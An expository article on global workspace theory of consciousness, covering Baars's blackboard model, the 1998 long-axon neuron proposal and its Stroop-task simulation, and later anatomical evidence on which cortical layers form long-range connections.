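# Long-range cortical connections as the basis of global workspace broadcast

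## Global workspace theory and the wiring of the cortex

Global workspace theory holds that information in the brain, such as a sight, sound, memory or plan, becomes conscious when many specialised systems that otherwise work separately can all use it at once. The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars set out the theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), largely by describing what such an arrangement does. In 1998 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed a version with a specific anatomy, the global neuronal workspace, in which cortical neurons with long axons carry the information between distant parts of the brain.

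### Processors, workspace and broadcast

Baars began by contrasting conscious and unconscious processing. Conscious processing is slow, prone to error and limited to roughly one thing at a time, but almost anything can become its content, and any two conscious contents can be related to each other. Unconscious processing is fast and runs in many places in parallel. Baars assigns it to processors, each of which is a set of processes that together serve one narrow function, such as identifying a colour, steering the eyes along a line of print or finding the meaning of a word.

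In the sentence "They all rose", the last word could mean the flower or the past tense of "rise". Baars describes experiments that tested whether the processor that looks up word meanings takes account of the sentence. Subjects heard the sentence, then got either "flower" or "stood", and had to decide quickly whether it was a real English word. For the first few hundred milliseconds, hearing "rose" in this sentence did not speed up the answer to "stood" more than the answer to "flower", so the sentence was not yet affecting the look-up. After that, it began to favour one meaning. The listener is never aware of both meanings at once, but other experiments that Baars cites indicate that the unconscious meaning stays active in the nervous system alongside the conscious one.

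Some mechanism therefore has to select one meaning. In Baars's model, processors compete to place a message in the global workspace, a limited-capacity system that sends its current content to all the processors. They can also cooperate. For example, a processor for grammar and another that tracks the scene (a courtroom as the judge comes in) might jointly support the reading in which people stood up. Once that reading wins, the workspace broadcasts it, delivering it to many processors that can use it. The listener can then repeat the word, remember it an hour later, judge that the moment is solemn, or stand up too. The flower meaning may linger in the look-up processor, but it has none of these effects.

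Baars uses an analogy to explain why a message should go to every processor, even though most will have no use for it. A hall full of experts, each with a private jargon, faces a problem that none of them can solve alone. Nobody knows in advance which expert will be able to contribute, so it makes sense to write the message on a large blackboard where all can read it. Space on the blackboard is limited, so those who want to write on it have to compete.

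The blackboard came from Hearsay, a speech-recognition program of the 1970s that pooled the guesses of separate "knowledge sources" in a shared memory. It could understand almost 1,000 words from any male speaker in a normally noisy room. Its designers then found a better way to track the acoustic signal, which let one component do the work of several, and they dropped the shared memory from the successor program, Harpy. Baars saw a parallel with human practice, in which a new skill takes conscious effort while many processors have to cooperate on it, then fades from consciousness as a single specialised processor takes over.

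### Conscious access

The theory is mainly about conscious access, the availability of a content to the processors behind memory, speech and deliberate action. For this reason, Mashour, Roelfsema, Changeux and Dehaene (2020) use "conscious access" in place of "consciousness" in their review, *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*. Blindsight illustrates the absence of such access. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet some of them guess reliably whether a line shown there is horizontal or vertical, as Block (1995) recounts in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. The information is in the brain and can influence a forced choice, but the patients cannot reason from it or report it as something they saw.

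Dehaene and Naccache, in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), postulate that this global availability is what people subjectively experience as a conscious state. Block separates availability from experience, meaning what it is like to see or to be in pain. The dispute is still open. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, propose treating availability and experience as joint conditions for consciousness. Phillips replies, in *In defense of a distinction*, that this excludes experience without access by definition alone.

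Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, cites experiments with masked words as evidence that access goes with wide distribution. The experimenter flashes a word, then immediately shows a pattern that keeps the viewer from becoming aware of the word. The masked word activates little beyond the visual areas that recognise words. Without effective masking, the same word activates those areas more strongly and also activates parietal and prefrontal cortex. Some of that extra activity may come from the task, since participants who see a word usually have to report it. Mudrik and colleagues note that prefrontal activity typically shrinks considerably when participants don't have to report, although most such studies still find parts of prefrontal cortex linked to conscious vision. The distribution may therefore be less global than the theory's name suggests.

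### Neurons, layers and areas

A neuron receives signals through branching dendrites and sends its own along an axon, whose branches end on other neurons. The pyramidal neuron, named for its cone-shaped cell body, is the main excitatory cell of the cortex. Excitatory cells make the neurons that receive their signals more likely to fire. In a pyramidal neuron, one long dendrite rises from the tip of the cone towards the surface of the brain, and several shorter ones spread from the base. A dendrite usually extends a few hundred micrometres, while the neuron's single axon, with all its branches, can run to many centimetres. Some axons stay close to the cell body, and others travel to a distant part of the cortex or down to the spinal cord.

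These cells sit in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Its average thickness in humans ranges from 1.5 to 4.5 millimetres, according to *Role of cerebral cortex in the neuropathology of Huntington's disease*. Anatomists divide the sheet into six layers and number them from the surface down. Layer I contains mostly the tips of dendrites and horizontal axons. The other five all contain pyramidal neurons, but their axons tend to go to different places, and *Fate and freedom in developing neocortical circuits* gives the standard scheme:

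| Layer | Where its excitatory neurons mainly send their axons |
|---|---|
| II and III | Other parts of the cortex |
| IV | Nearby cortical neurons; this layer is the main entrance for signals from the senses |
| V | The midbrain, the hindbrain and the spinal cord |
| VI | The thalamus |

Anatomists often group layers II and III together as layers II/III. Connections between cortical areas start preferentially, but not exclusively, in the upper layers, according to *A brief sketch across multiscale and comparative neuroanatomical features*. The paper also suggests that an abundance of these connections may be why the upper layers are thicker in humans and other primates.

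The surface of the cortex is divided into areas, patches that anatomists can map and that differ in their cells, connections and functions. *Neuron Names* puts the number at over 180 in humans and about 42 in the mouse. For some functions, an area corresponds roughly to a processor, but a processor is whatever performs a given function, which may take several areas or a small part of one. Baars called much of the cortex a mosaic of tiny specialised areas, but added that most functions have no sharp boundaries and that it is hard to specify what the so-called association areas do.

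Cell bodies, dendrites and short axons make up the grey matter of the cortex. Many longer axons run in bundles through the white matter underneath and re-enter the grey matter elsewhere. The white colour comes from myelin, a fatty sheath that speeds up the signal. The largest bundle, the corpus callosum, joins the two hemispheres. A long-range connection links a cortical area to one beyond its immediate neighbours, though studies use different cutoffs.

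Signals can also travel between parts of the cortex through the thalamus, a pair of cell masses near the centre of the brain. The thalamus relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex, mainly to layer IV. Layer VI sends axons back to the thalamus, and *Excitatory neuronal connectivity in the barrel cortex* describes this loop as feedback that adjusts how strongly the relay cells respond.

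According to Mashour and colleagues, Baars's 1988 theory placed the workspace mainly in a diffuse activating system that extends from the reticular formation, in the brainstem, through the thalamus. They object that this confuses the level of consciousness, such as being awake or in a coma, which the reticular formation controls, with its content, such as a red rose or a yellow sun. The functional theory stayed much the same, but by 2005 Baars was writing that conscious contents spread "presumably" along fibres between cortical areas and between the cortex and the thalamus.

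### Nodes, edges and hubs

Graph theory provides concise terms for comparing such proposals. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a graph of the brain, each node is usually a cortical area, and each edge represents the axons between two areas.

In a network of five areas, A, B, C, D and H, suppose that H has an edge to each of the other four and that A and B also share an edge. Five nodes form ten pairs, so five edges give a graph density, the share of possible connections that exist, of 0.5. The path length between two nodes is the smallest number of edges a signal has to cross. It is 1 from A to B and 2 from C to D, through H. H is a hub because it has four connections, while no other node has more than two, and because it lies on the shortest route between five of the six pairs that do not include it. In larger networks these two features do not always occur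 together, since a node with few connections may be the only bridge between two big groups.

Rearranging the same five edges into a ring, from A to B to C to D to H and back to A, removes the hub but leaves the density and average path length unchanged.

| Network of five nodes | Edges | Graph density | Average path length | Connections per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H joined to all, plus A to B | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 for H, 1 or 2 for the rest |
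| Ring | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 for every node |
| Every pair joined | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 for every node |

If damage removes H from the hub network, C and D have no connections left. The ring without H becomes a chain, in which a signal from any remaining node can still reach every other, though getting from A to D now takes three steps. A brain has far more nodes than these networks and may have many hubs. A connective core is a set of hubs that are densely linked to one another and through which distant parts of the network communicate.

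Axons carry signals in one direction, which the example has so far ignored. When direction is counted, five areas have twenty possible connections instead of ten. The reach of a part is the set of parts that its signals can get to, either directly or within a stated number of steps. If axons ran from H to C and none ran back, C would have no reach, even though signals from every other area could get to it.

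Broadcast requires paths between distant parts of the cortex, but the paths alone are not enough. In 1988 Baars wrote that any neuron in the cortex can be reached from any other by passing through no more than six or seven neurons in between. Yet he also stressed that most of what the brain is doing at any moment is unconscious. A signal can die out on the way, or arrive in a form that the receiving processor cannot use. The layout of the connections also does not determine which of several competing contents will be broadcast.

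### What the theory might require

Global workspace theory describes a function, which leaves open whether carrying it out requires certain cells, a certain network pattern, or only connections with wide reach. *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (Block, 2001) distinguishes functionalists, who identify consciousness with a role, from physicalists, who identify it with whatever fills that role, in this case something biological. Requiring a certain network pattern is a position between these two, because a pattern of connections is more specific than a role and less specific than a type of cell.

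On the cell reading, a workspace must consist of pyramidal neurons with long axons. On the network reading, it must have a certain pattern of connections, such as a connective core, but can be made of any material. On the reach reading, the wiring only has to let any selected content reach every processor.

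## The 1998 proposal that long-axon neurons form the workspace

### Mental effort without a central area

Working out 37 − 9 takes attention and conscious effort, while seeing a room or reaching for a cup does not, even though vision and movement require far more computation. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) starts from this contrast. Anatomy and brain imaging had linked effortless tasks to specialised brain systems, but people can also combine those systems in ways they have never practised. Someone who becomes conscious of an item can evaluate it, memorise it, act on it or talk about it.

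Dehaene and colleagues proposed that the neurons responsible for exchanging signals between brain areas are scattered over many areas, in different proportions, and that their long axons join them into a single system. They proposed this because anatomists had found no "cardinal area" that receives signals from all the others and sends signals back.

### Baars's earlier candidate

Baars had chosen the activating system of the brainstem and thalamus because he wanted a structure that was closely tied to wakefulness and attention, that many processors could compete to enter, and that could send its output to essentially every part of the nervous system. The reticular formation receives signals from all the sensory and motor tracts, and some thalamic neurons send axons to all parts of the cortex.

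Baars illustrated the idea with a person who hears a speech sound on the left just as a glass falls on the right. Auditory and visual areas of the cortex analyse the two events, then compete for access to the thalamus and perhaps the reticular formation. If the person half expects the glass to fall, the processors that would move a hand to catch it support the visual signal. The winning signal loops down to the thalamus, which spreads some of its main features to the rest of the cortex.

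In this scheme the cortex supplies the content and the thalamus distributes it. That partly answers the objection by Mashour and colleagues that Baars confused the level of consciousness with its content. Another difficulty is that the rising thalamic fibres would have to carry enough detail to specify to the receiving areas what is falling and where. Connections between cortical areas could carry such detail directly, but Baars mentioned them only as a possible addition.

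Newman and Baars (1993) then moved much of the workspace into the cortex. By that time, anatomists had found that the thalamic projections once thought to be diffuse were fairly orderly, with preferred targets. Newman and Baars proposed a "tangential intracortical network", a mesh of fibres that runs parallel to the cortical surface. When a pyramidal cell fires, its main axon carries the signal to a distant target, while side branches excite dozens of neighbouring columns of cells. The mesh included the fibres between cortical areas, but Newman and Baars emphasised patterns of activity that spread through it from column to column. They kept the thalamus and brainstem as systems that steer attention.

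Global workspace theory already included pyramidal cells and cortical fibres before 1998. Dehaene and colleagues added a definition of workspace neurons, a rule for estimating how many of them each area contains, and a working simulation.

### From cortical layers to cortical areas

Dehaene and colleagues defined a workspace neuron as one that exchanges signals with similar neurons in other cortical areas through long excitatory axons. These axons can end on inhibitory as well as excitatory neurons, so a workspace neuron can help silence distant cells. Processors rely on local and medium-range connections instead. The definition does not include a length that separates medium-range from long-range connections.

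The anatomical argument has three steps:

1. Long connections between cortical areas, including those that cross the corpus callosum, start mostly from pyramidal cells in layers II and III.
2. How much an area contributes to the workspace should therefore depend on the share of its pyramidal neurons that lie in those two layers.
3. That share is especially high in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, and in the inferior parietal cortex, further back. These areas should contribute the most.

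The second step assumes that the proportion of long-axon cells within layers II/III is roughly constant across the cortex, which does not follow from the first step. Even if most long axons start in these layers, the proportion of neurons there that have one could differ from area to area. Suppose that 60% of the pyramidal neurons in one area lie in layers II/III and that one in ten of those has a long axon. In another area, only 40% lie in these layers, but three in ten of them have long axons. Workspace neurons would then make up 6% of the pyramidal neurons in the first area and 12% in the second, so ranking the areas by the share of neurons in their upper layers would put them in the wrong order. Dehaene and colleagues gave no counts that would establish that the proportion is constant.

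The third step rests on the work of Constantin von Economo, who in 1929 divided the human cortex into five structural types. Type 2 covers much of the frontal lobe, and type 3 is found in parietal cortex. Changeux and Dehaene (2008), in *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, quote his descriptions of type 2 as having large, well-formed pyramidal cells in layers III and V, and of type 3 as having smaller, more slender and more numerous ones. These passages describe the size, shape and abundance of cells, partly in layer V, but do not measure the share of pyramidal neurons in layers II/III, on which the argument depends.

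More direct evidence for the connections came from monkeys, in which the neuroscientist Patricia Goldman-Rakic had described a dense network of long-distance connections linking dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with parietal and temporal areas and with cingulate areas on the inner face of each hemisphere. This supports the choice of areas without any reasoning from layers. However, Goldman-Rakic saw the network as a set of separate parallel circuits, each specialised for one kind of information, whereas a workspace requires those circuits to converge. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) acknowledged the mismatch and suggested that humans might have more convergence than monkeys, or that monkeys might have more than Goldman-Rakic had first thought.

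Neurons in layers II/III have strong two-way links with the thalamus through layer V. In the 1998 proposal, Dehaene and colleagues expected these loops to sustain workspace activity and give the workspace direct access to the processors. They did not present layer V as a source of the long connections between cortical areas.

### The simulated network

The simulation was meant to show that a scattered set of units could take control of specialised processors without anyone programming the right rule. Its task was the Stroop test, in which a person sees a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "green" in red ink, and has to name the ink colour. This is hard because reading the word is the stronger habit.

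The network has four input units for the colour words, four for the ink colours and four for the spoken names. Each word unit and each colour unit connects directly to the unit for its name. The connections from words are stronger, since people read words more often than they name colours. These units are the processors, and they exchange signals with a separate population of workspace units. Each excitatory unit stands for about 100 real neurons and has two inhibitory units, one for ordinary processing and one that lets the workspace suppress a processor.

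Dehaene and colleagues made the connections between processors and workspace random but patchy. The chance that a processor connects to a given region of the workspace follows a bell curve, as does the chance that the region connects back. Two units rarely connect in both directions, but a workspace region that receives signals from many of a processor's units is very likely to send signals back to some of them, so the connections are reciprocal only statistically. Because the connections are patchy, some workspace units will already have connections that suit the task, and learning then has to select those units and keep them active.

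Workspace units influence processors through a gating rule. The activity S of an excitatory unit is

S = sigmoid(S_asc × F(S_desc)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

S_desc is the weighted sum of the signals descending from a higher level, here the workspace. S_asc is the weighted sum of all the unit's other inputs. The function F turns S_desc into a multiplier that is 1 when S_desc is zero, rises towards 2 when it is strongly positive, and falls towards 0 when it is strongly negative.

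If S_asc is 2, the unit's activity is 0.88 with no descending signal (F = 1). Full amplification (F = 2) raises it to 0.98. Full suppression (F = 0) lowers it to 0.50, the formula's value for zero net input, so the unit stays active but loses its advantage over its competitors. The table shows this for a colour unit and a word unit, with made-up ascending inputs of 2 and 3.

| Unit | S_asc | F | Activity |
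|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, no descending signal | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Word, no descending signal | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Colour, fully amplified | 2 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Word, fully suppressed | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |

Without the workspace, the word unit is the more active of the two. With it, the colour unit wins, although neither input has changed.

The rule multiplies a processor unit's other inputs by the signal from the workspace. If those other inputs add up to zero, the unit's activity stays at 0.50 whatever the workspace sends. The workspace can therefore strengthen or weaken the input a processor already receives, but it cannot supply content that the processor is not getting by another route.

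The network learns from a reward signal R, which is +1 after a correct response and −1 after an error. The connection between two excitatory units changes by

Δw = ε × R × S_pre × (2S_post − 1),

where S_pre is the activity of the sending unit, S_post that of the receiving unit, and ε sets the speed of learning. If the sender is fully active and the receiver is at 0.9, a correct response strengthens the connection by 0.8ε and an error weakens it by the same amount. If the receiver is only at 0.2, a correct response weakens the connection by 0.6ε. The weights can't go below 0 or above 7.

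Two faster mechanisms determine when the workspace becomes active and how long it keeps the same pattern. The first is a vigilance signal that modulates all the workspace units through the same kind of gating. Each correct response reduces vigilance by 10%, and each error raises it halfway to 1. A single error therefore raises vigilance from 0.2 to 0.6, and it takes eleven correct responses in a row to bring it back below 0.2. The second mechanism temporarily halves the strength of connections between units that were both active when an error occurred, so a workspace pattern that leads to a wrong answer tends to break down and allow another to form.

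### Learning the Stroop task

The network was first given two routine tasks, naming an ink colour with no word present and reading a word printed in a conflicting colour. Direct connections to names were enough for both, in the second case because the word pathway is stronger than the colour pathway. Some workspace activity appeared if vigilance started high, but neither task required it, and vigilance soon dropped.

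Dehaene and colleagues illustrate a 200-trial run in which the Stroop task began without warning after trial 20. The network kept reading the words and made a series of errors. Vigilance rose, and workspace units suddenly became active in patterns that changed from trial to trial. This search phase lasted about 30 trials. Patterns that led to the wrong name tended not to come back, and the network eventually settled on one that worked. That pattern amplified the colour units, suppressed the word units, and had strong internal connections that kept it active between trials. In other runs, which started from different random connections, the network always found such a pattern after roughly 5 to 50 trials, though the units in it varied.

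In the effortful phase that followed, the workspace stayed highly active, even on the occasional trial where word and ink agreed. Any lapse in its activity led immediately to an error, and each error set off a new burst of activity. Meanwhile, the reward rule slowly strengthened the direct connections from colours to names and weakened those from words. As the task became routine, the network completed longer and longer runs of correct trials without the workspace, until the processors could handle the task alone. Baars had described the same course for human skills.

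When the network had to hold its answer until after the stimulus had gone, even plain colour naming needed workspace activity, because the loops between the workspace and the processors kept the colour units active without input.

Earlier models of the Stroop test included units that already represented the rule "attend to the colour". The 1998 model was a real advance because it found the rule by trial and error. It is much more limited as a model of consciousness. Someone who easily names a series of colour patches still sees the colours, but the simulated workspace is inactive during that task. The workspace units track effort. Dehaene and colleagues acknowledged this, limiting their claims to effortful tasks and stating that they did not aim to give a full description of a conscious workspace.

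The simulation also does little broadcasting. The colour information travels to the naming units over direct connections present from the start. The workspace determines which of two existing routes prevails, and it has only two kinds of input and one kind of output.

### Layers, axon lengths and delays

The simulated network has no cortical layers, and its equations include no physical distances. The workspace units' connections are labeled "long-distance", but they have weights and no lengths, and signals take no longer to cross them than to cross short connections. Dehaene and colleagues do compare the basic arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory units to a column of cortex, and the bell curve gives the workspace a rough spatial order. But a unit belongs to the workspace because of its pattern of connections and its sensitivity to vigilance and reward.

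The Stroop results therefore cannot support the claim about layers II/III, because the program would give the same results if its workspace units stood for neurons in layer V, thalamic cells or components on a chip. Evidence for particular cells has to come from anatomy. The results do support the claim that a population organised with scattered two-way connections, multiplicative gating and selection by reward can learn to override a habit.

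Later simulations were much closer to real tissue. Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache (2011), in *The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access*, describe networks of spiking neurons that include upper, middle and lower cortical layers, a thalamus and realistic delays. These networks have four areas in a hierarchy. Each area sends signals up to the next through fast synapses and slower signals down to all the areas below it. A brief stimulus could die out on the way up or trigger ignition, the sudden self-sustained activation that Dehaene and colleagues expect when a content becomes conscious.

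This simulation also left out the part most relevant to the workspace. Two stimuli could compete in the higher areas, but the further long-distance connections that were assumed to broadcast the winner to the rest of the cortex were not simulated. The layers were built in from the start, so the runs show that a cortex-like circuit can ignite, but not whether a circuit without those layers could.

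### The main prediction

According to Dehaene and colleagues, the key prediction to test with brain imaging was that the areas active in conscious, effortful tasks are the ones with strong long-distance connections to other parts of the cortex. They added that these connections were "presumably associated with dense cortical layers 2 and 3". If the most active areas in effortful tasks had many long axons that started in other layers, the prediction about connections would still hold, but the one about layers would be wrong.

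Based on the simulation, activity in such areas should be absent in routine tasks, appear suddenly when a new task begins, fluctuate during the search for a rule, stay high while the task takes effort, fade with practice and return after an error. It should also last through a delay. Imaging studies had already found much of this in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Both were active in difficult tasks, including the Stroop test, and became less active with practice. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex became active when people had to search for a new rule for sorting cards, and activity in the anterior cingulate correlated closely with people's errors.

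The argument from layers and the imaging evidence only partly match. The argument from layers singles out dorsolateral prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex, whereas the imaging evidence is mainly about dorsolateral prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. The paper also names the anterior cingulate as part of the evaluation circuits, which are processors, so its activity could reflect the detection of an error and not the workspace's response to it. Changeux and Dehaene later pointed out that von Economo's type 2 also extends over cingulate cortex, which makes the two sets of areas more similar. But the prediction is about how activity and long-distance connections go together across areas, and none of these imaging studies measured the connections.

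Imaging also gave some support to the other half of the theory. Words shown too briefly for people to notice could set off a chain of processing, from perception through meaning to the primary motor cortex. Activity can therefore travel a long way through the brain and remain unconscious, so the theory has to explain consciousness by more than the distance a signal covers.

Dehaene and colleagues predicted two classes of inhibitory neurons. The axons that descend from the workspace are excitatory, so they can suppress a processor only by exciting inhibitory neurons inside it, called gating neurons. These should scale down the response of their targets and be active mainly when a person is trying to ignore something. Ordinary inhibitory neurons should subtract from the response and be active during any processing. Researchers could distinguish the two classes with electrical recordings. Dehaene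 and colleagues also expected the chemical systems that signal reward and vigilance to target workspace neurons specifically, so researchers could identify these neurons by something other than their axons.

### Later versions, 2001 to 2026

Three years later, Dehaene and Naccache widened the theory from mental effort to conscious access in general. They were more tentative about the layers, writing that an area's contribution to the workspace "might be" related to its share of pyramidal neurons in layers II/III, and that activity in those layers "may be" tightly correlated with consciousness. They proposed testing this with imaging fine enough to separate the layers while a person or monkey views a different picture with each eye. People shown two pictures this way see them alternately, one at a time, so what they are conscious of changes while the stimulus stays the same.

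In the 1998 proposal, long axons must tightly connect distant workspace neurons because these neurons have to enter a shared, self-sustaining pattern of activity. The proposal also requires that, for a processor's content to become conscious, the neurons that represent it have connections both to and from the workspace. Systems without these connections, perhaps including those in the brainstem that control blood pressure, would stay unconscious however hard a person tried to introspect. This makes the workspace somewhat less global than in Baars's version, where its content goes to every processor.

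Dehaene and Naccache tied the workspace less closely to particular brain areas. In their account, it has no sharp anatomical border, since different circuits join and leave it from moment to moment. They characterised consciousness by a "style of activation", in which distant areas mobilise one another, and not by a location in the brain. They still expected workspace neurons to be especially dense in prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex.

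In 2008 Changeux and Dehaene repeated the stronger claim about areas almost word for word, while noting that long connections arise "primarily (though not exclusively)" from layers II/III. They also gathered more anatomical support. In the 1890s the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal had called pyramidal neurons "psychic cells" and noted the long, branching axons of those in layers II and III. More recent studies had found that the dendrites of layer III pyramidal neurons become more complex from the visual areas at the back of the brain towards the prefrontal cortex, and from small monkeys to humans. More complex dendrites suggest that a neuron can combine more inputs, but they do not show how far its axon goes or how many areas it reaches, so this evidence addresses only half of the definition of a workspace neuron.

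In 2011, Dehaene and colleagues put function first, with the main postulate that conscious access is the global availability of information. They treated layers II/III as the means, because the thickness of these layers makes the workspace's massive connectivity possible. They again wrote that long connections come mostly from these layers and that the neurons that form them are especially plentiful in prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate cortex. But in setting out the model, they no longer used the share of neurons in layers II/III as a formula for how much each area contributes.

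By 2020 the deeper layers had a larger role. In their review, Mashour and colleagues gave the key role to large pyramidal cells in layers II/III but added a contribution from layer V, and they traced the widespread connections between cortical areas to both layers II/III and V/VI. They cited recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys in which feedback had its strongest effects in layers II/III and V. They also cited evidence that the loops that sustain activity run through the thalamus and the cerebellar nuclei, and concluded that conscious access is not purely cortical.

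Mashour and colleagues say the 1998 paper had already proposed that deep layers are involved. They are right about the loops through the thalamus, which the paper assigned to layer V, but not about the long connections between cortical areas, which it assigned mostly to layers II/III. If layers V and VI also supply a substantial part of those connections, the thickness of the upper layers is a poor guide to how much an area contributes.

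The same review describes the workspace as a "router" of millions of neurons spread across many regions, which can amplify a piece of information, sustain it and make it available to specialised systems. This role is broader than in the Stroop simulation, where the workspace only had to favour one fixed route over another. The description also leaves out what the router is made of.

Both ways of talking appear in Dehaene's 2026 lecture at the Collège de France, *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?* The slides still show large pyramidal neurons in layers II/III with long-range axons, now next to a map of a densely connected core of cortical areas. They list dendritic integration theory among the theories that are converging, although the crucial cells in that theory are layer V pyramidal neurons, which receive feedback from distant parts of the cortex. Dehaene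 also describes conscious access as "a global and flexible routing system" and consciousness as a computational property that machines could therefore have. On that view, the brain happens to do the routing with long-axon pyramidal neurons, and a machine could do it with something else.

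## Which cortical neurons have long axons, and how many connections they make

In 1998, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux had little quantitative anatomy to support their premises about layers II/III and long axons. Anatomists have since counted the cells in each layer that form these connections and traced the complete axons of thousands of single neurons in mice and monkeys. Researchers have also estimated how many axons run between two areas of the human brain.

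### Upper and deep layers

To find out which cells send axons to an area, anatomists inject it with a retrograde tracer, a substance that the ends of axons take up and carry back to the cell bodies. Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy of hierarchy*, injected eleven areas of macaque cortex and counted the labelled cells in the areas that projected to them. For each connection they calculated the share of cells in the upper layers:

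share = S / (S + I),

where S is the number of labelled cells above layer IV and I is the number in layers V and VI, the deep layers.

Earlier work on vision had shown that connections leading away from the primary visual cortex (V1), towards areas that carry out later stages of processing, start mostly in the upper layers and end in layer IV. These are called feedforward connections. Feedback connections run the other way, start mostly in the deep layers and avoid layer IV. Markov and colleagues used this pattern to define a connection as feedforward if more than half of its cells lie in the upper layers. The share of upper-layer cells was 89% for the connection from V1 to MT, an area that responds to motion, and 0.04% for the connection to the visual area V4 from the perirhinal cortex, which has a role in memory. Other connections formed a continuous spectrum between these extremes. *Structural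 Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* uses the same measure in a smaller monkey.

By this definition, feedforward connections come mostly from the upper layers. Whether long connections in general do so depends on how many of them are feedforward, and on how far the cells in each layer project. The number of projecting cells falls with distance in both directions, but at different rates. Among feedforward cells, those in the upper layers project further. Among feedback cells, those in the deep layers do. Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures*, divide the cells into four populations:

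| Location of the cell bodies | Direction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Upper part of layers II/III | Feedback | Short |
| Lower part of layer III | Feedforward | Long |
| Layer V | Feedforward | Short |
| Layer VI | Feedback | Long |

Long axons therefore come mainly from one place in the upper layers and one in the deep layers. Among 339 pathways in and around the visual cortex, Markov and colleagues found twice as many feedback as feedforward ones, although the feedforward pathways contained more cells on average. Feedforward pathways accounted for nearly 80% of the cells that projected less than 10 millimetres, while feedback pathways accounted for about 60% of those that projected farther. These percentages describe pathways, not layers, and a feedback pathway can include some upper-layer cells. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that long connections come overwhelmingly from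 layers II/III.

The connections between prefrontal and parietal cortex matter most to the global neuronal workspace. Markov and colleagues left prefrontal areas out of their analysis of distance because these areas tend not to follow the rules that hold elsewhere, but they did report which layers the projecting cells were in. Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex projects to area 7A, in the inferior parietal cortex. The upper layers contained 68% of the projecting cells in subdivision 46d, 47% in 9/46v, 44% in 9/46d and none in 46v, though the zero may come from very few cells. In the opposite direction, the upper layers contained 26% and 30% of the cells in 7A that project to the two parts of the frontal eye field, which helps direct the gaze. Overall, these connections come from both upper and deep layers, with the deep layers supplying about as many cells as the upper layers or more.

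The deep layers play an even larger role in mice. Weiler, Teichert and Margrie (2025), in *Layer 6 corticocortical neurons are a major route*, injected a retrograde viral tracer into the primary visual, somatosensory or motor cortex of 18 mice. Each injection labelled cells in almost every area of the same hemisphere and in most areas of the other. For the visual and motor cortex, layer VI was the largest source of input from both hemispheres. For the somatosensory cortex, layers II/III contributed as much as the deep layers to input from the same hemisphere, but less to input from the other. Weiler and colleagues counted cells in every area outside the injected one, including its immediate neighbours, and studied only primary areas, which are at the bottom of the hierarchy and receive mostly feedback. Injections in prefrontal cortex might show a larger share from the upper layers.

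Besides distance and direction, the similarity between areas also matters. The anatomist Helen Barbas and colleagues developed a structural model in which areas with similar cells and layers tend to have stronger connections, and the degree of similarity also predicts the layers where axons start and end. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022), in *The highways and byways of the brain*, point out that similar areas are usually close together, but lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex are similar, far apart and relatively strongly connected. This supports the workspace theory's choice of areas without relying on the thickness of layers II/III.

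It is fair to say that long feedforward connections come mostly from layers II/III, if that means the lower part of layer III, but this is not true of long connections as a whole. The 1998 formula for an area's contribution to the workspace would therefore include many upper-layer cells that project only a short distance and miss the long axons from layer VI.

### Precise and diffuse connections

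The layers also differ in how widely they spread a signal. Markov and colleagues injected two different dyes two to three millimetres apart in V1 or V4, then mapped the cells each dye labelled in other areas. In the upper layers, each injection labelled a compact zone of cells, and the two zones overlapped little. Neighbouring points in one area therefore receive input from largely separate upper-layer cells in another, an arrangement anatomists call point-to-point connection. The zones in the deep layers were on average 12 times larger for V1 and twice as large for V4, and more of the deep cells contained both dyes because their axons had branched to both injection sites. Upper-layer cells were precise in both feedforward and feedback connections, so precision varies with the layer rather than the direction of the connection.

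Broadcast requires both precision and spread, because a specific content has to reach many processors. In the 1998 proposal, a single type of neuron in layers II/III provides both. In the macaque visual system, upper-layer connections are more precise than deep-layer ones, which fan out more. A workspace made from this cortex would probably depend on both sets of layers. The upper layers might carry the details while the deep layers change how strongly many areas respond, but this is a guess from the anatomy, because none of these tracer experiments measured the signals.

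### The case for layer V

The neuroscientists Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum proposed dendritic integration theory, which centres on layer V pyramidal neurons and mostly concerns their dendrites. A large layer V neuron receives feedforward signals mainly near its cell body. Much of the feedback from other areas arrives in a separate zone, the tuft of branches at the top of the neuron's long dendrite, in layer I. When both zones are active together, the neuron responds much more strongly than to either input alone. According to the theory, conscious processing depends on the coupling between the two zones, which lets a neuron combine sensory signals with their context.

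The large layer V neurons with broad tufts are poor candidates for sending signals over long distances within the cortex, at least in mice. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Classification of Cortical Cells and Quantitative Projectomic Mapping*, analysed the complete shapes of 2,874 mouse neurons from about 15 cortical areas and sorted them into ten types, two of which are in layer V. The large, broad-tufted neurons send their axons mainly to structures below the cortex, and their cortical branches usually reach only adjacent areas, though neurons of this type in prefrontal cortex reach more widely. The other layer V type has a small tuft, projects to many cortical areas, and is the most common source of connections to the opposite hemisphere.

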